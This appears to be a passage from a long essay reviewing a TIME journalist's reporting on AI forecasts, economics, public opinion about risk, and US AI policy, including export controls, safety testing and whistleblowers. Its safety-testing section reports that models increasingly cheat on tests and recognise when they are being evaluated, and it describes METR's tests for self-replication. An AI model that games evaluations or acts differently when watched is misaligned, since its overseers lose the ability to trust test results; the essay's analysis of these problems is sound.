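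| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This is a poor record for the superforecasters, whose scepticism Henshall used as a counterweight to the experts, but it does not show that they are bad at forecasting. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and biological weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. Short-term accuracy did not correlate with any particular view of long-term risk. The tournament so far gives little reason to trust one group over the other about AGI, but it does give a reason to discount the superforecasters' 1% forecast for 2030, since they made it with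 the same expectations of slow progress.

The AI researchers were also too cautious about mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

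The survey's wording was stricter, since it required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The milestone as written may therefore not have been met yet, but 2050 now looks much too late.

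More recent forecasters did not predict this either. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that includes these results, also reports that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a very large effect, but well short of machines doing every task.

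Henshall reported that the researchers gave even odds that AI could produce a Top 40 song by 2028 and a New York Times bestseller by 2029. heise online's *Walk My Walk* reports that an AI-generated song has topped Billboard's chart of country songs by digital sales, where reaching the top takes far fewer buyers than on the main chart. Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026) reports that AI-generated artists had reached Billboard's top 100 charts by March 2026. Neither report describes an AI-generated song in the Top 40.

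Chart rules make the forecast harder to test. The music blog djrobblog reports that Billboard kept a song made with AI off the Hot 100, its main singles chart, although the song had earned enough points to enter. The survey question required only a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, so a ban would not count against the forecast. The 2028 date looks reasonable, and perhaps slightly late.

The company leaders' predictions are harder to judge. The two to three years that Amodei gave for "human-level" AI ended in August 2026. By then, models could do some mathematics that almost no human can, but in November the leading ones still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Henshall's article does not define "human-level," so it is unclear whether these models qualify.

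### An economist who disagreed with his field

In April 2024 Henshall profiled the economist Anton Korinek under the headline "The Economist Sounding the Alarm on AI". According to TIME's summary, Korinek is unusual among top economists in believing that policymakers should take AI's power to disrupt more seriously. His disagreement with colleagues is similar to the one Grace described to Henshall, about how much the world is likely to change.

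In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, published five months after the profile, Korinek (2024) argues that progress towards AGI will make labour less important to the economy. He expects unprecedented gains in productivity, but also disrupted jobs and doubts about the value of education. If most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages, an economy that needs little labour has to distribute income in some other way. The argument depends heavily on AI being able to do nearly all work, so it matters a great deal whether that happens in 2047 or 2116.

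In UVA Darden's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* (2025), Korinek recommended that governments prepare for a transformation while choosing policies that would still work if AI developed gradually. His interviewer noted that many economists thought fears about jobs were overblown and that Korinek sounded more like a technologist. His background may partly explain this. He taught himself programming and studied neural networks as a teenager (Sablik, *Anton Korinek*, 2025).

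He is less isolated now. In *Please Look Up*, the newsletter writer Ojha describes a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. The statement warns that AI may bring a larger economic change than the Industrial Revolution in a fraction of the time.

### Opinion about the risks

Henshall reported experts' views on the dangers of AI rather than the public's. TIME lists twenty articles by him from February to May 2024, and none of their headlines or summaries mentions a public poll. The closest are an article on investors' predictions for AI and one on a dating site that runs prediction markets. Billy Perrigo wrote TIME's July 2024 story about a poll, after Henshall had left.

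Henshall's main figure on risk comes from the AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. He also wrote that 89% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about deepfakes, but the survey paper by Grace and colleagues gives 86% for false information including deepfakes.

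The 5% figure is accurate, but it hides how much the answers varied. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Grace and colleagues also put three more direct questions to separate groups, about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

- Asked about "future AI advances" causing it, 1,321 people gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.
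- Asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing it, 661 people gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.
- Asked about AI advances causing it within the next 100 years, 655 people gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

Respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to imagine. The first can't be more likely, since losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Of the respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, 71% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

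The public's answers vary even more. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which draws on about 28 polls from Henshall's first months at TIME and earlier that year, cites one poll with a median extinction risk of 1% by 2100 and another with 15%. In a related study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. Without such examples, people may answer 1% or 5% simply to mean "unlikely".

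Poll results on policy also vary with the options offered. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, 72% wanted to slow the development and deployment of AI and 12% wanted to speed it up. A poll by the research firm Public First included the option of continuing at about the same pace, which 39% chose, while 33% chose to slow down and 11% to accelerate. Both polls found far more support for slowing AI than for speeding it up, but only the YouGov poll found a majority for slowing it.

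Fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem, and when pollsters listed other threats, people worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics than about AI. AI Impacts concluded that the public could not really believe in a 15% chance of extinction from AI.

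## What he reported about AI policy

Henshall's policy articles draw on government documents and interviews with officials, congressional staff and think-tank researchers, some of whom he quoted repeatedly. Divyansh Kaushik, for example, appears in his articles on President Biden's executive order, the Senate's AI forums and lobbying, first as a think-tank researcher and later as a vice president of an advisory firm. Most of his interviewees' warnings about weak rules were right, but they talked mainly about how well the Biden administration's policies would work and hardly discussed how long they would last.

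### What a president could do alone

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, Henshall reported in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) that much of its 63 pages told government agencies to carry out studies or write guidance. The part with the most immediate effect on AI companies required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about its development plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of any safety tests.

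By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments of text would just cross the order's threshold (6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶). No model had yet crossed it. GPT-4 had used about a fifth as much compute, an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Closing that gap would take about 2.3 doublings, or roughly fourteen months at the pace Henshall quoted from Epoch AI. This fits an official's statement, at a briefing before the order came out, that the threshold should not cover existing models but would probably cover the next generation.

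The threshold was a stopgap until the commerce secretary could define which models were dangerous enough to report. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall that experts didn't know how to do this, and called compute a "crude proxy" for what a model can do. Kaushik worried that companies would design models to stay just under the threshold. Reasoning models have since added another problem, because a threshold on training compute excludes the compute they use when they answer.

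The order did not specify what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test, and experts also disagreed about this. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology called it "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the government could block the model's release or even order its deletion under the Defense Production Act, the national security law that the reporting rule relied on. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought that requiring disclosure was already "very aggressive" and that action against a developer would have a weaker legal basis. Toner thought Congress would have to reinforce the order's tentative rules and deal with matters largely beyond a president's control, such as the use of AI in criminal justice.

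Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, which left these legal questions unanswered. Toner's point about the limits of executive power proved decisive, but in a simpler way than anyone in the article described, because a president's successors can revoke his orders. Biden's order had support "from the very top", so Kaushik had thought it more likely to succeed than Trump's 2019 AI order, which only one department properly carried out, but depending on the president's support also left it exposed to a change of president. Henshall's article does not mention that a new president might revoke the order, even though an election was a year away. Neither does Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023), which predicted that without action from Congress the order would probably be the only AI law in the country for a long time.

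Compute thresholds remained in use after the order ended. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as GPT-4's did. California's SB 53, a safety law for advanced models signed in September 2025, uses Biden's figure of 10²⁶.

### Why Congress did not fill the gap

Henshall had followed Congress since his first article for TIME, on Schumer's explainability proposal of June 2023. Under the proposal, someone refused bail on the advice of an AI system, for example, should be able to find out why. Developers could not yet provide such explanations, because few of a model's parameters correspond to anything a person would recognise. For simple systems, such as those that assess loan applications, software tools can identify the factors that mattered most. But the tools often give conflicting results, so one might identify the applicant's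 credit score and another their income.

Language models are even harder to explain. The reasons a chatbot gives for its answers may be false. Researchers from New York University, Cohere and Anthropic told two models that a Christian and a Muslim had fled the scene of a bombing, and asked who had probably planted the bomb. The models tended to answer "Muslim" and did not mention social bias as an influence. OpenAI tried looking inside a model instead, using GPT-4 to label every artificial neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, and found several that seemed to match recognisable concepts. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's nonprofit research lab, said that such interpretation was "often no better than random". She expected that an explainability law would either stifle innovation or go unenforced.

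Schumer thought Congress would need "months" to pass AI legislation. That autumn, he invited company leaders, academics and campaigners to a series of private forums. Henshall reported for TIME in October 2023 that everyone at the first forum agreed some legislation was necessary, and everyone at the second agreed AI innovation needed significant federal funding. There was no such agreement on the bills themselves. One proposal would have required developers of models like GPT-4 to get a licence, submit to independent audits and accept legal responsibility for harm. Another would have let companies certify their own systems as safe. Klon Kitchen, a policy analyst at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, expected Congress to end up with "incremental, narrow fixes", particularly with an election approaching.

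The House of Representatives started later, in February 2024, when its leaders appointed a task force of twelve members from each party. Henshall interviewed eight of them for TIME's *How a New Bipartisan Task Force Is Thinking About Artificial Intelligence*. All eight feared the effect of AI-generated fakes on elections, but they disagreed about the threat of human extinction. Don Beyer, a Democrat studying for a master's degree in machine learning, argued that even a one in a thousand chance was too high to ignore. Sara Jacobs, also a Democrat, said that attention to that risk was distracting people from harms AI was already causing. Bill Foster, a physicist, gave a practical reason for having a task force. He had once counted seven committees that claimed authority over some part of information technology, and he thought this meant none was really in charge.

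Beyer was "very optimistic" that Congress would send Biden something meaningful to sign that year. The task force delivered its report on 17 December 2024, six weeks after the election. According to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), it contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, but the outgoing Congress had almost no time left to act on them.

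Henshall (2024) reported in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. The longer TIME version adds that 334 of the 451 were doing so for the first time. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, spent $80,000.

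Henshall explained that both sets of figures have serious limits. OpenSecrets, the group that compiled them, counted any organisation whose lobbying forms included "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Two congressional staffers told him that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that more of them wanted to talk about AI. The spending totals also cover every subject a company lobbied on, so the gap in spending on AI itself could be much smaller. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups being outspent, put big technology companies' advantage over civil society at between five and ten to one.

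Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had publicly called for regulation, but people who attended or knew about private meetings told Henshall that companies there tended to push for permissive or voluntary rules. The evidence is a few interviews, some anonymous, and doesn't show which company said what. Kaushik partly disagreed, saying that most companies were trying to strengthen national security or the economy while also looking after their profits.

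Kitchen's forecast was the most accurate in these articles. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), a report by a consumer group that favours regulation, found that Congress had still not meaningfully regulated AI by early 2026. The clearest exception, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, was a narrow fix of the kind Kitchen predicted. It criminalises publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

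It is less certain that lobbying caused the delay. Some lawmakers and lobbyists thought it had, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more in the first quarter of 2026 than ever before. But a law would have faced obstacles even without lobbyists, because Congress was closely divided and facing elections, and its members disagreed about what a law should do.

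In his articles, Henshall did not predict that the federal government would try to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2023 and 2024, state laws looked like a substitute for a federal one. He reported a trade group's count of 191 state bills by September 2023, a 440% increase on the previous year. He also spent a paragraph of the task force article on a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety tests. Wiener said he would have preferred a single federal law. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 but signed Wiener's later one, SB 53.

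Trump then issued an executive order in 2025 that, according to Public Citizen, attempts to bar states from regulating AI. His administration has since proposed a framework for federal legislation. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the plan to override state laws is a central point of conflict with Congress, where some members have long opposed doing so.

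### Chips and China

The Biden administration had more power over exports than over what companies did at home. In October 2022, it banned sales to China of the most capable AI chips and some of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. In an October 2023 explainer for TIME, Henshall described them as slower versions of Nvidia's best chips that complied with the rules, and reported that the government was banning them too.

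The loophole was more specific than that. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it calculated quickly and also exchanged data quickly with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so the speed of the connections matters, but Nvidia could reduce it while leaving most of the chip's calculating power intact. As CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, from a Washington think tank, explains, the Commerce Department decided that this criterion was too easy to game and dropped it. It also cut the threshold for processing performance from 4,800 to 1,600 and added a test of performance density:

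performance density = processing performance ÷ area of the chip

Without such a test, a company could sell small, efficient chips that each stayed below a performance limit, and the buyer could combine many of them.

Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Henshall that the new rules were much tighter on chips but might still leave loopholes for manufacturing equipment. He predicted that this combination would encourage China to build up its own chip industry, and thought the government had listened to industry too much. No one in the article mentioned memory. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, Chinese firms could still buy huge quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which modern AI chips need, until the United States restricted it in December 2024.

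The first loophole had lasting effects. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training V3, the basis of the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, on 2,048 H800 chips. Henshall's sources did not predict that Trump would later loosen the controls. Raimondo had said that officials would probably update them at least once a year, and the article discusses which gaps they would close next. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

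Two weeks after the chip rules came out, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, committing to cooperate on the risks of AI. Henshall and Gordon (2023) asked whether this meant much. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, thought it did not, because the United States had declared "something close to economic war on China". He added that American diplomats often complained that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said rivals can still cooperate where their interests coincide, as the Americans and Soviets did on the 1968 treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

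Trager's example shows that such cooperation is possible, but the two superpowers already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep others from getting them. China was behind in AI and wanted to catch up. Drexel suggested that China might support strict international rules if its leaders decided that export controls had made catching up impossible, because the rules would also slow the Americans. He and Trager were both considering whether China would cooperate, but at the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the joint declaration and the United States refused.

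### Safety tests that were not ready

Much of the policy Henshall covered depended on testing. Biden's order asked companies for test results, the EU's AI Act required tests of particularly powerful models, and the Bletchley Declaration made developers responsible for carrying them out. OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to check that their systems were safe before releasing them or building stronger ones. In March 2024, Henshall examined whether anyone could test AI safety reliably in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, one of his best policy articles. He found people in government, industry and nonprofits who admitted that the methods were unfinished.

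The article is mainly about METR, a nonprofit with twenty staff that Beth Barnes founded after leaving OpenAI. METR first tested whether a model could earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more copies of itself. It then broadened its tests to other complex tasks that a model might carry out without supervision.

A model may fail such a test because it had poor instructions, so METR's researchers give it every advantage they can. They look for the prompts that produce the best performance, supply useful tools and train the model further on skills it would need, such as searching through many files. If it still gets nowhere near the goal, they can be fairly confident that it is safe to release in this respect, and that a slightly stronger model would be too. This reasoning only holds while models fail by a wide margin. Barnes told Henshall that METR would become less sure of its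 assessments as models improved, and that she could not rule out self-replication within five years.

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, objected that immature tests could do harm by giving companies an excuse to continue. "You shouldn't build policy on this," he said. He also doubted METR's independence, because companies could withdraw access from an evaluator that criticised them. Barnes agreed it would be better to stop building larger models until people understood the risks, but thought imperfect tests were an improvement while development continued. She wanted the government to require companies to give evaluators access. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thought testing had distracted people from more important measures, such as making companies liable for the damage their models cause.

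The US government's AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute, was part of Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department. On 21 May 2024 she published the institute's strategy and plans for a global network of similar institutes (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*), and gave Henshall an interview in her office. In Henshall (2024), *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future*, she recalls that OpenAI showed her GPT-4 in February 2023, before its release, and that she used it to write a speech "alarmingly close" to her own prose. Biden had made her responsible for controlling access to advanced chips and ensuring that AI systems were safe. Henshall noted that she was popular with the leaders of the companies she was supposed to steer, citing praise from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whom he identified as one of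 her advisers.

Within about a year, the institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). The Trump administration let companies continue to have their models tested there voluntarily, and told the center to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Barnes did not get the federal right of access she had asked for.

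The problems with testing have since got worse, much as METR's staff feared. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR explains that companies had been treating poor test scores as evidence of safety, an argument that fails once models score well. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers sometimes get days with a new model instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and larger tests are becoming too expensive to run.

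Chan, who has since left METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. This may be the hardest problem now, and Henshall's article doesn't mention it. METR's method relies on a model showing what it can do when given every advantage. If the model can tell it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

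### Employees who wanted to warn the public

If outside testers see only part of what companies do, employees are another possible source of information. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" regulators, board members and the public. Henshall and Perrigo interviewed two of them for TIME. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had signed an agreement not to criticise the company so that he could keep the right to sell his shares. OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he still thought the interview might cost him millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, even though he believed he was giving up a similar sum.

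The letter's signatories wanted new protection because existing rules mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. No law specifically covered the development of advanced AI, so an employee could see something dangerous that broke no rule. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism, to create ways of raising concerns with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after those channels failed. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues keeping each other's confidences. Henshall and Perrigo replied that this argument partly depends on the company's leaders behaving responsibly, which recent events had called into question. Their reply is fair but doesn't fully answer Achiam, because some information about dangerous capabilities could itself be harmful if it leaked.

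In September 2024, Saunders told the Senate that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024). According to LawAI, a legal research group, the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers to propose a federal law protecting AI whistleblowers. California passed its own law first, SB 53, which protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

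Another public warning came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Fortune, 2026). He thought that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly. The protections that Saunders and Kokotajlo asked for would make it safer for someone like Coxon to speak, but they would not oblige a company to slow down.
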